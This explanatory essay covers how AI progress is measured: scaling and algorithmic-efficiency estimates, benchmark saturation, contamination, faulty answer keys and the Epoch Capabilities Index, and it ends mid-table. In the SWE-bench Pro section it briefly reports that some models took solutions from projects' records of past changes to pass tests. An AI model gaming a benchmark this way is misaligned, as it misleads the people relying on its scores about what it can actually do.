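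The loss is an average over every token, and most tokens have little to do with any particular skill. A model may need specialist knowledge for only one word in a thousand. Predicting that word better barely changes the average, but it could determine whether the model answers a medical question correctly.

Many tasks also require several correct steps in a row. In a calculation with ten steps, raising the accuracy of each step from 80% to 95% raises the share of correct results from 11% to 60%. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many apparently sudden new abilities reflect steady improvement that researchers had scored as all or nothing. Even when the underlying improvement is steady, a user who needs the whole calculation still gets something new.

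Training after the prediction stage also changes a model's abilities, and the loss formula does not cover this later training. The original GPT-4 used far more training compute than the GPT-3.5 models, but it was much worse at chess than gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct.

### Better methods

Researchers measure improvement in methods by how much less computation a developer needs to reach the same performance. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) uses results from more than 200 models published between 2012 and 2023. It estimates that the computation needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months, which is a nearly threefold reduction each year. The paper attributes 60% to 95% of the improvement in performance over the period to more computation and the rest to better methods.

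A newer estimate gives methods a larger role. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, first combined results from 38 benchmarks into one capability score per model, as the Epoch Capabilities Index does. They then assumed that

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

where k expresses how much extra computation helps and b stands for the quality of the methods. The difficulty is that newer models usually have both more computation and better methods. To separate the two, the researchers used three generations of Meta's Llama models. Within each generation, Meta had trained four sizes of model with the same recipe, so differences in capability should come from computation alone. The average value of k was 0.168.

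With k fixed, the researchers could calculate b for every other model. Among the most capable models it rose by 0.297 a year. To get the same gain from computation alone, a developer would have to multiply it by

e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6

every year. The answer depends heavily on k. The first two Llama generations imply gains of five and four times a year, while Llama 3.1 implies 20 times, and the researchers could not explain the difference. Their full range runs from 1 to 50 times.

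By the same figures, scale and better methods each account for roughly half of recent progress. The capability of the best models rose by about 0.55 units a year. Better methods contributed about 0.3 of that, and fivefold annual growth in training compute would add 0.168 × ln 5 = 0.27. But Ho and colleagues put the contribution of methods anywhere between 0.1 and 0.5 units, so its share could be anywhere from less than a fifth to about nine tenths. Also, b includes everything except the computation in the final training run, so gains from buying better training data or letting the model write for longer before answering would be counted as better algorithms.

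In December 2025, Aaron Scher, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimated a much higher rate, 16- to 60-fold a year. He measured how quickly the computation needed to train a model to a given level falls after another model has first reached that level. Catching up is easier than getting there first, because a developer can train a small model on the answers of a large one, a method called distillation. The small model's total doesn't include the computation used to train the large one. Ho and colleagues left out distilled models, which probably explains much of the gap between sixfold and 60-fold. Scher's estimate is useful for predicting how soon a small company could copy a current ability, but it overstates how fast methods are improving at the frontier.

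All these estimates assume that a better method saves the same proportion of computation for small and large models. Hans Gundlach and colleagues tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). The 2024 study by Ho's team implied an efficiency gain of about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach's team removed the main innovations of those years from a small model one at a time, and found that they accounted for less than a 10-fold gain. Adding other innovations from the literature brought the total to less than 100-fold.

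Most of the missing gain depended on scale. When the researchers trained transformers and an older design, the LSTM, with increasing amounts of computation, the transformer's advantage grew. Extrapolating to the size of frontier models, they could explain a 6,930-fold gain, more than half of it from the switch to transformers. The transformer design would have brought little gain on the computers available in 2012.

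So it makes limited sense to ask what share of progress belongs to scale and what share to methods, just as one can't say how much of a rectangle's area comes from its width. Some researchers avoid the question by multiplying the gains together. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), multiplies yearly gains of 1.5 times from better hardware, 2.5 times from investment and 3 times from methods, rounds the product from 11.25 down to 10, and calls the result effective compute. This is a convenient summary of the trend, but it hides the dependence that Gundlach's team found, and would exaggerate the gain for anyone who has the new methods without the new data centres.

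### Computation at answer time

The scaling laws of 2020 and 2022 describe only how models learn to predict text. Since 2024, companies have also put a lot of computation into reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems whose answers a program can check, and training makes the steps in its successful attempts more likely. This process produces reasoning models, which use more computation per answer because they write out long intermediate work. A model that writes 10,000 tokens uses about 100 times as much computation as one of the same size that writes 100.

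When OpenAI introduced o1 in September 2024, it reported results on a difficult American school mathematics exam with 15 questions. Its ordinary model, GPT-4o, averaged 12%, while o1 averaged 74% with one attempt per question. The o1 score rose to 83% when OpenAI took the most common answer from 64 attempts, and to 93% when a trained scoring program chose among 1,000. Reinforcement learning and longer answers both contributed to the jump from 12% to 74%, and their effects can't be separated from these results. Going from one attempt to 64 raised the score by nine points and changed only the amount of computation, which increased 64-fold.

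Reasoning models have also improved faster than others. Epoch AI reports that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. Some of that difference may be because companies have put their best researchers and most of their budget into reasoning models.

Agents can continue this kind of work for hours, testing and revising a solution. *Long-Horizon Scaling* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the extra hours help by testing ten models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, on 71 research and engineering tasks from two benchmarks. The average score rose from 38.3 out of 100 at an early checkpoint to 44.9 at the end of the run. On one of the benchmarks, the checkpoint was at 4 hours and the run ended at 12.

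The gains were less even than the average suggests. In the first interval measured, 83% of models improved their solution to a typical task, compared with 48% in the last. On tasks that involved speeding up computer systems, three of the four models had made at least 91% of their later gains by the time they had used 60% of the budget. The recorded score was always the best so far, so it could never fall, which makes even the shrinking gains look a little better than they were.

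Zheng and colleagues also designed a rule for stopping runs that were unlikely to improve. It saved about a third of the computing time and reduced scores by only 2% to 3%, so much of the computation at the end of a long run achieves very little, though it makes a large difference on a few tasks. GPT-6 Astra solved three more of Bloom's mathematical problems when Epoch AI gave it bigger budgets and different settings.

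Running AI models is also becoming more efficient. According to Epoch AI, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times over the past year, while the raw computing capacity of its AI chips grew 2.6 times, so each unit of raw capacity supported about 1.8 times as much agent work. The price of reaching a fixed benchmark score has fallen even faster. Genewein and colleagues cite one estimate that it falls by a factor of 5 to 10 a year and another that it falls by a factor of 13, but competition between companies also lowers prices.

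### Limits to further growth

Data may run short first. Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the world has about 300 trillion tokens of good public text, and that developers would run out of it between 2026 and 2032. Hoffmann's rule gives a similar date. At 20 tokens per parameter, 300 trillion tokens would suit a model with 15 trillion parameters, and training it would take 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP. That is 54 times the compute used to train Grok 4. If training compute grows fivefold a year, it will reach that level around the start of 2028.

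Genewein and colleagues reply that models could learn from data they generate themselves, by acting in simulations and in the real world. Reinforcement learning already works this way in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the result. It is much less clear whether it will work as well for giving legal advice or designing experiments, because nobody has an easy and reliable way to score the attempts.

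Epoch AI describes electricity as a key constraint on data centres, but the record for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to its *AI data centers*, and builders can complete a gigawatt site in about two years. Companies can also split a training run between sites, as Google did for Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI for GPT-4.5. Limits on training time are harder to avoid. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* finds that training runs have become 1.4 times longer each year and at that rate would last a full year by about 2029. Few companies would want to train for longer than a year, since a model that took two years to train would be out of date on release.

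Chips are already scarce. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that the number of tokens the world can produce is growing by a factor of three to four a year, while demand is growing by a factor of about ten. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that the largest cloud companies could not meet demand even though they were about to invest nearly $700 billion in a year. The leading AI companies have some room to grow by taking capacity from other users, because OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20% to 30% of the world's AI computing capacity in 2025. But this would be a one-time increase of at most a factor of five.

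Lack of money has not yet stopped any AI developer from scaling up. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examined Anthropic's plans and concluded that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. But training costs can't rise 3.5-fold a year for long. At that rate, if a training run costs $1 billion today, its counterpart in five years would cost about $525 billion. Total investment is already growing more slowly than that. Epoch AI's newsletter mentions a projection of over $1 trillion for 2027. Unless the total goes well beyond $1 trillion, that is less than one and a half times Axios's figure for 2026. If chips keep improving at their recent rate, the computation this money buys would slightly more than double each year.

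If growth in training compute slowed from fivefold a year to twofold, the formula of Ho and colleagues would predict annual gains about a quarter smaller, provided that methods kept improving at the same pace. Methods might improve more slowly, however, because researchers need compute to test new ones, and the transformer became so valuable only because available compute kept growing.

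## Why do tests stop measuring progress?

Estimates of how much scale and better methods have contributed to AI progress depend on benchmark scores, but a benchmark stops measuring progress when the best models eventually answer almost every question correctly. Even before that, a score can mislead if a model saw the answers in training or the answer key contains mistakes. Two testers can also get very different results from the same questions.

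### From ImageNet to FrontierMath

A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so near the maximum that it no longer separates them. Researchers have repeatedly replaced saturated tests with harder ones:

| Test | Start | Best score at the start | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet contest | 2010 | 72% | 98% (2017) |
| GLUE | April 2018 | 70 | 88 (July 2019) |
| MMLU | September 2020 | 44% | 92% (2024) |
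| Humanity's Last Exam | January 2025 | 9% | 44% (February 2026) |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | July 2025 | about 5% | 97.6% (September 2026) |

The ImageNet figures are the percentage of photographs for which one of a program's five guesses was the correct label. A GLUE score is an average over nine language tasks, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions written by specialists in many fields. The 44% is Google's figure for Gemini 3.1 Pro without tools, and newer models probably score well above it.

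Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems written by professionals. Some of its problems can take experts weeks, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, which reported a record of 13% for GPT-5 Pro in autumn 2025. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reported 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro in early 2026. At about that time, Heidelberg Laureate Forum's *Why We Are Running Out of Mathematics-Based AI Reasoning Benchmarks* reported that FrontierMath's makers expected it to saturate in a year or two. Only about six months later, GPT-6 Astra solved 40 of the 41 unpublished Tier 4 problems, a score of 97.6%, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds to 98%.

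A newer test can stay useful longer than an older one. Programs passed the average human score on GLUE after 14 months, while the later MMLU remained useful for about four years. How long a test lasts depends partly on how far beyond current models' abilities its makers set the difficulty.

A program could beat the human score on GLUE without understanding language as well as people do. In 2019 Tom McCoy and colleagues suspected that programs were using a shortcut on one of its tasks, assuming that one sentence follows from another if it uses the same words. They wrote pairs of sentences for which this rule fails, such as "The doctor was paid by the actor", which does not imply "The doctor paid the actor". BERT, a leading language model of the time, got fewer than one in five of these pairs right, while guessing would have got half.

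### Why the same progress looks slow, then fast

A percentage can't fall below 0 or rise above 100, so it distorts the speed of progress. Ho and colleagues found that benchmark scores roughly follow an S-shaped curve as models improve. In its simplest form, a model of capability C taking a test of difficulty D scores

score = 1 / (1 + e^(D − C))

This is the same kind of curve as the Elo formula. Suppose C starts four units below D and rises by exactly one unit a year:

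| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 2% | 5% | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% | 95% | 98% |

Capability grows at a constant rate, but the score gains 3 points in the first year, 23 in the fourth and 3 in the last. Someone who followed the test from year 1 to year 4 would think progress was accelerating, while someone who started in year 5 would think it was stalling.

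Small gains near the top of the scale can also matter a lot. Between years 7 and 8 the share of wrong answers falls by more than half, which could decide whether an office can use the system unsupervised. The forum post *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* points out that a person who gets six questions out of ten right is not 50% better at mathematics than one who gets four.

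### Leaked answers

Contamination means that a model has seen a test's questions or answers in training. It is hard to avoid when the test comes from public material, as SWE-bench Verified does. Each of its 500 tasks gives a model a bug report from a public software project and the code as it stood before programmers fixed the bug. The model writes its own fix, and hidden tests check whether it works. The original fixes are on the web, where AI companies collect training data.

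OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a search for contamination. GPT-5 prompted three other models about each task for up to 15 turns to draw out details it had not given them. All three reproduced details of at least some tasks or their solutions. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced parts of a task's description and fix, with the correct line numbers, when given only the task's identification number. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a programmer's comment word for word, and GPT-5.2 reproduced an exact fix from a fragment of the task description.

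These examples don't show how much contamination raised the scores. Stronger evidence of its effect is that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a setting called `edit_only`, which the task did not explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning included the possibility that a later version of the software had added this setting.

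Epoch AI keeps most of FrontierMath's problems unpublished, but OpenAI paid for the benchmark and has access to part of it. When GPT-5.4 Pro was tested, OpenAI had access to 28 of the 48 unpublished Tier 4 problems and their solutions. The model solved 25% of those 28 and 55% of the 20 that OpenAI had not seen. A leak would have produced the opposite pattern, though the difference could be chance. GPT-6 Astra's result is better evidence that a leak does not explain high scores. Astra missed only one of the 41 problems on the corrected test, and unless OpenAI's access has changed, at least 13 of those 41 were problems the company had not seen.

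### Faulty questions

OpenAI also checked whether the SWE-bench Verified tasks were fair. At least six software engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. They found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). The most common fault was that the hidden tests required details a correct solution didn't need. One test required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that wasn't in the task description, so a working fix with a different name failed. Other tests checked for features that weren't part of the task.

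The engineers reviewed only tasks that a strong model had trouble with, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the other 362 tasks. But the 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of the whole benchmark, so a model that had never seen the answers would struggle to score much above 84%. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the previous six months, and the test itself may have caused much of that slowdown. OpenAI was criticising a benchmark on which it competed with other companies, but its evidence counts against its own models too.

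OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement in February 2026 and withdrew the recommendation later that year. The best score on the new test's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. After AI agents reviewed these, a researcher judged 200 broken, while engineers working separately judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken. A separate audit, described in the forum post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, found 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable.

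If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model can score 80.3% only by passing at least a third of the broken ones. It can pass some of these because their tests accept incomplete fixes. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, which would explain most of those passes, but the agents found it in only 4.1%. Copying may account for other passes. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models took solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

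Expert authors also make mistakes. In May 2026 Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that by June the organisation had corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350. Scores rose, but the ranking of models stayed broadly the same, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*.

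The correction also makes earlier Tier 4 scores harder to interpret. Nineteen of the original 50 problems needed correcting or removing. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38% on the old set by solving 18 of the 48 unpublished problems. If the old answer key would have marked correct answers to all the faulty problems as wrong, the model solved 18 of about 29 sound problems, or 62%. The rise to 97.6% would then be about 36 percentage points instead of 60, which is still large.

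### One test under different conditions

A score describes a model together with its harness, the number of attempts, and the time and money allowed. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of solving each problem in one attempt. If the tester gives it ten attempts and counts any success, it will solve

1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 89%

of them. This assumes that every problem is equally hard and that the attempts are independent. A model that always solves the same fifth of the problems and never solves the rest will score 20% however often it tries. Real tests fall in between. In October 2025, AI models had together solved 57% of FrontierMath's problems at least once, according to Epoch AI's *AI in math*, while no model had solved even a third in a single run.

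OpenAI announced in December 2024 that o3 had scored over 25% on FrontierMath, but the released version scored about 10% when Epoch AI tested it in April 2025. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists three possible reasons. OpenAI may have used a stronger harness or more computation per answer, and it tested o3 on 180 problems while Epoch AI used 290. The released model also differed from the one OpenAI announced. Without knowing this, a reader comparing the two scores would conclude that o3 had become much worse.

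The Tier 4 results also come from tests run under different conditions. Epoch AI's staff obtained GPT-5 Pro's 13% by entering the problems in a web app that let the model search the web and run code. Their standard procedure provides Python but no web search. It makes the model answer once it has used 660,000 tokens and ends the conversation at a million.

Budgets matter most on hard problems. GPT-6 Astra, for example, solved some Erdős problems only with more money and different settings. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% on the puzzle test ARC-AGI-3 with one harness and 99.9% with another.

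Old and new scores are rarely directly comparable, even on identical questions, because testing methods have changed. When GPT-3 took MMLU in 2020, the testers showed it five examples and took the answer letter to which it assigned the highest probability. A reasoning model may write several pages before answering. A fairer way to compare capability is to test each model with the best setup available for it and report the cost. Some researchers would instead hold the method fixed so that only the model changes, but a fixed method from 2020 would hide one of the main improvements since then, the ability to make good use of several pages of reasoning, which GPT-3 lacked.

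### How developers and test makers influence scores

Developers work on the tests they know customers and journalists will look at. In April 2025 Meta entered a version of its Llama 4 model in LMArena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. That version took second place, but Meta had tuned it for conversation and released a different one, which ranked much lower. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) showed that Meta had privately tested 27 versions on the site before the launch.

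Choosing the highest-scoring of many versions raises the score even when all are equally good. If 27 equally good versions each have a random error of about 10 rating points, the highest-scoring one will on average appear about 20 points better than it is.

Test makers also select, but in a way that lowers scores. Humanity's Last Exam tested each proposed question on several leading models and rejected it if they answered it correctly. About 70,000 submissions produced some 13,000 questions that the models failed, and reviewers reduced these to 2,500. The models' low scores at launch were therefore partly a result of this selection.

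This method also raises the share of faulty questions. Suppose people submit 1,000 questions, 50 of which have a wrong official answer, and the models fail all 50 and 20% of the 950 sound ones. The filter keeps 50 faulty questions and 190 sound ones, so the faulty share rises from 5% to 21%. Reviewers can remove some of the faulty questions, but only if they know the subject well enough. FutureHouse, a research laboratory, estimated in 2025 that published research contradicts about 29% of the exam's official answers in chemistry and biology. The organisers later estimated about 18% for the same subjects.

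Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) argues that test makers can no longer rely on text questions that are easy to grade and that experts can answer in a few hours. They will have to give up at least one of those features, or stop requiring that human experts do better than the models. The Erdős problems drop the requirement that experts do better, since no person had solved them when the test began. There were therefore no answers to leak, but future models may train on the solutions that people and AI systems have found since.

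### How long benchmarks last

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied 60 text benchmarks and judged 29 of them highly saturated. They compared the best score on each test, s₁, with the fifth best, s₅, and asked whether the gap was larger than chance would produce:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

saturation index = e^(−R²)

SE is the standard error of the gap, which measures how much the gap would vary by chance. An index near 1 means the test can't separate the top five models, and the researchers called an index of 0.7 or higher high.

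The result depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues calculated the standard error (SE). The usual formula uses the number of questions, n, but they used √n so that a few enormous tests would not dominate the study. Take a test with 10,000 questions on which the best model scores 92% and the fifth best 90%. With √n, SE is 4 points and the index is 0.78, so the test counts as highly saturated. With n, SE is 0.4 points and the index is almost zero. When they switched from √n to n, only 18% of the tests stayed in the same category, out of five. The order of the tests changed much less, so the study is a better guide to how tests rank by saturation than to how many are saturated.

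Age and size were the best predictors of saturation. About 43% of benchmarks less than two years old were saturated, compared with 55% of those over five years old, though chance could explain that difference. Larger tests were less saturated, partly because more questions mean a smaller standard error in the formula. The researchers also concluded that keeping questions secret does not protect a test from saturation, but the evidence is weak because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private.

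The formula doesn't include how high the scores are, so a test on which all leading models are stuck at 10% would also have a high index. The researchers call this stagnation, and better models may make such a test useful again. The causes of real saturation are also hard to separate. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (Deveci and Ataman, 2025) attributes it both to better models and to test questions that have probably entered training data.

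### What does a score measure?

Even when a test has clean questions and a correct answer key, it can be unclear what its score measures. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that a score is evidence of a capability only once the tester has defined that capability. Answering 3 + 4 − 1 requires addition and subtraction, so a wrong answer doesn't show which skill is missing. Averaging over many questions also treats every question as equally informative. Jo and Wilson tested seven small models and found that one got the same share of questions right on two tasks, but a method that accounts for difficulty rated its ability higher on the task with harder questions.

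Their other objection concerns errors. Classical test theory, which psychologists developed for people, assumes that

observed score = true score + random error

so the errors cancel out over many questions. A language model's errors are less random, because rewording a question or changing the instructions can raise or lower its results systematically. A benchmark usually has one wording per question, often by the same few writers, so adding more questions in the same style may not remove the bias. Asking each question in several ways can reduce it.

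Jo and Wilson also consider the reply that developers need a quick, simple number, and that it only has to predict success in real use. They accept both uses, but they think anyone who cites the number as evidence of scientific progress should state the assumptions behind it.

A stronger reply is that models that score well on one test tend to score well on very different ones. Ho and colleagues found that a single capability number per model explains on average about 81% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 40 results. That would be very unlikely if each test measured only something peculiar to itself. Jo and Wilson's own experiment also supports this reply, since simple averages and the method that adjusts for difficulty ranked the models in mostly the same order.

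A correlation between test scores across several generations of models is weak evidence that the tests measure the same ability. Taller children tend to know more words because they are usually older. Similarly, newer models usually have more training compute and better methods, which raise most scores together. Differences are clearer among models of similar age. For example, GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Fable 5.1 on mathematics but trails it on software engineering, according to Epoch AI.

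Even when benchmark scores reliably show which of two models is better, they can be unreliable for measuring how much better it is. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) built a capability scale from benchmark scores to estimate how fast the price of a given level of capability had fallen. Ten older benchmarks linked earlier models to later ones. Zhu could test nine of them for contamination and found signs of it in six. Removing those six barely changed the ranking of models (the correlation was 0.998), but under two of the three statistical methods it roughly halved the part of the estimated price fall that came from rising capability.

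## Can systems of different generations be put on one scale?

Language models from about 2019 onwards can be put on a rough common scale because many of them were given some of the same tests. Deep Blue and Watson can't be put on that scale. Deep Blue can be compared with later systems at chess and Watson at quiz questions, but neither can be compared with them in general ability.

### Ability, difficulty and slope

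Schools had to compare scores from different tests long before AI researchers did. A pupil who scores 70% on a hard exam may know more than one who scores 90% on an easy exam. Item response theory is a statistical method that uses test results to jointly estimate the ability of the test takers and the difficulty of the questions.

Ho and colleagues applied the idea to AI models in their study of 38 benchmarks, which Google DeepMind paid for. Three of the five researchers work at Epoch AI and two at DeepMind. Item response theory normally uses the answer to every single question, but few benchmarks publish those, so the researchers treated each benchmark as one big item and used its average score. Their formula is

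expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. A model whose ability equals the difficulty should score 50%. With α = 1, this is the S-shaped curve that makes steady progress look slow, then fast, then slow again.

The slope determines how sharply a benchmark separates models. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks that have the same difficulty, 145.4, on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) but different slopes:

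| Model's ability | Score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

A model has to gain about 35 points of ability to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only 13 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI, the steeper benchmark, is better at separating models whose ability is close to its difficulty, but it also saturates sooner.

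A computer searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all the known scores. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models, covering slightly less than a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They gave the program no release dates or training compute figures, so the rise in ability they found over time comes from the scores alone.

### Linking two tests

Suppose that every slope is 1, and that model A scores 73% on test X and 12% on test Y. Turning the formula round gives

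C − D = ln(score / (1 − score))

For test X this is ln(0.73/0.27) = 1, so A's ability is 1 unit above the difficulty of X. For test Y it is ln(0.12/0.88) = −2, so A is 2 units below Y. Test Y is therefore 3 units harder than X.

Model B took only test Y and scored 50%, so its ability equals Y's difficulty, which is 3 units above X's. If B took test X, it should score 1/(1 + e⁻³), or about 95%.

Without model A, we still know that B's ability matches the difficulty of Y, but we no longer know how hard Y is compared with X. If the two tests are equally hard, B would score 50% on X. If Y is 6 units harder than X, B would score 99.8%. Both possibilities fit the data perfectly, and giving B a thousand more questions from Y would not help us choose between them.

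One shared model is enough here only because we assumed the slopes. If Y had a slope of 0.5, A's score of 12% would put A 4 units below Y instead of 2, and B's expected score on X would be 99%. With a slope of 2, it would be 88%. In theory, a second model that had taken both tests would be enough to determine Y's slope, but real scores contain errors, so a reliable link needs many shared models.

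Anthropic adapted Epoch AI's method and added hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few results connect the internal benchmarks to the public ones, so Anthropic's scores cannot be compared with Epoch's published index, although both come from the same kind of calculation.

### Where would Deep Blue and Watson go?

Elo ratings use the same kind of model. The opponent's rating replaces the test's difficulty, and the slope is the same for everyone, ln(10)/400 or about 0.0058 per rating point. One unit in the example above is therefore 174 Elo points. Kasparov corresponds to model A because he had played both Deep Blue and many other strong players.

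Deep Blue can be compared with today's language models through a chain of games against common opponents, both human players and chess engines. Deep Blue rates roughly 700 points above the best general-purpose language model on this comparison.

This tells us only about chess. If chess were the only link between Deep Blue and a general scale, Deep Blue would rank above every language model, and the formula would predict that it would also beat them at chemistry and programming. Even among language models, chess is a particularly poor guide to general ability. Zhu ranked the models by general ability and by ability on individual benchmarks, which he estimated from their answers to single questions. For chess puzzles, the correlation between the two rankings was only 0.098, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the same order. The median across the five benchmarks he could check this way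 was 0.728.

Watson is easier to compare with language models than Deep Blue is, because quiz questions draw on broad knowledge. The 38 benchmarks that Ho and colleagues used include TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and several language models have answered *Jeopardy!* clues. If we assume a slope of 1 and ignore differences in the clues and the grading, Watson's 75.4% would put it 0.4 units above Qwen2.5-14B (67%) and 1.8 below Claude Opus 4.8 (about 95%).

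That comparison is reasonable for quiz playing but not for general ability. Qwen2.5-14B can write a short program and solve a school mathematics problem. Watson could do neither, although the formula gives it a slightly higher ability and so would predict that it could do both at least as well.

If Watson were instead given zero on every test it had no way of attempting, no single value of C could produce both its 75% on quiz questions and its zero on a reading test of similar difficulty. Epoch AI's rules would exclude Watson anyway, because a model needs at least four benchmark scores between 10% and 90% to be included in the index. Epoch AI also warns in its *FAQ* that a highly specialised model may get a low score despite being very capable in its own field.

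A formula with more than one ability does better. Jo and Wilson give the general form, which for two abilities is

chance of a right answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ − b))

Here θ₁ could be skill at chess and θ₂ skill with language. The parameters a₁ and a₂ measure how much a question depends on each skill, and b is the question's difficulty. For an ordinary game of chess, a₂ is zero, so we can estimate only θ₁ from Deep Blue's games.

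Even this formula can give a silly result because it adds the two abilities. A huge θ₁ could make up for having no language ability, so Deep Blue would be expected to answer a chess question written in English. Jo and Wilson describe another family of models in which a test taker needs every skill that a question requires and can otherwise succeed only by luck. These models suit Deep Blue better, but someone must first decide which skills each question requires.

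### The index from GPT-4 onwards

The ECI applies the method of Ho and colleagues to a growing collection of results, now from 41 benchmarks according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Ho and colleagues started their main analysis with models from 2023, because only a handful of models from 2019 to 2022 had enough results. Even the longer version that includes those earlier models starts 22 years after Deep Blue's victory and eight years after Watson's.

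The unit of the index is arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and places every other model relative to those two:

| Model | Released | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | fixed |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 | 133.0–138.0 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | 145.3–148.5 |
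| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | fixed |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 161 | |
| Best public models | late 2026 | about 174 | |

The figures with intervals come from Epoch AI, the 161 from ProPakistani and the 174 from Parekh.

A gap of about three points can mean that one model solves twice as many hard problems as another. Epoch AI lists GPT-5 nano at 138.8 and GPT-5 mini, at a medium setting, at 142.0. In Epoch AI's test on FrontierMath, GPT-5 nano solved 8% of the problems and GPT-5 mini solved 19%. The same gap might hardly show on an easier benchmark.

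Ho and colleagues looked for a change in the speed of progress by fitting two straight lines to the best models' abilities over time. They used a program to find where the lines should meet, and the result was April 2024. Ability rose by 0.352 units a year before then and by 0.689 units a year afterwards, which is 1.95 times as fast. AIgazine reported the rates as 8.1 and 15.3 points a year on the scale of the published index.

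The two sets of figures agree fairly well. In the paper, the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet has an ability of 1.81 and GPT-5 has 2.65. That gap of 0.84 units corresponds to 20 points on the index, so one unit is about 24 points. The paper's rates therefore convert to 8.4 and 16.4 points a year.

The evidence for a sudden change is weaker than the evidence for a steep rise. The researchers had decided in advance to count an acceleration as detected only if the rate of progress at least doubled, and their estimate of 1.95 times falls just short. On simulated data in which progress never sped up, their method still reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average. When they included the sparse results from before 2023, the estimated speed-up shrank to about 1.7 times and its estimated date moved to the middle of 2024.

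The best public models now score about 174, up from GPT-5's 150 15 months earlier. That is a gain of about 19 points a year, which suggests a somewhat faster pace than the 14 points a year that Epoch AI found for the period since September 2024. But this estimate uses only two scores, and one is a rounded figure from a newsletter.

### One ability or several?

A single number for each model's general ability predicts most benchmark scores well, but some of the errors follow a pattern. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, while Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models scored higher than predicted and several Claude models scored lower. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI analysed much the same data and found that adding a second number improved the predictions. He called it "Claudiness"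 because models with a high value were good at programming and poor at vision and mathematics, as Claude models often were at the time.

Zheng and colleagues summarised 29 benchmarks with five numbers per model. All 29 benchmarks contributed positively to the first number, so it is close to a measure of general ability. The second contrasted tests of agents carrying out tasks with tests of knowledge and reasoning, which supports the view that carrying out tasks is partly separate from knowing things. The study doesn't show that language models have exactly five abilities, because the researchers chose to keep five numbers.

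Recent results also fit badly with a single ability. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* has a table of benchmark scores that includes Humanity's Last Exam, with tools allowed, and the Remote Labor Index, a test of paid remote work. Three of the models scored as follows:

| | Humanity's Last Exam | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
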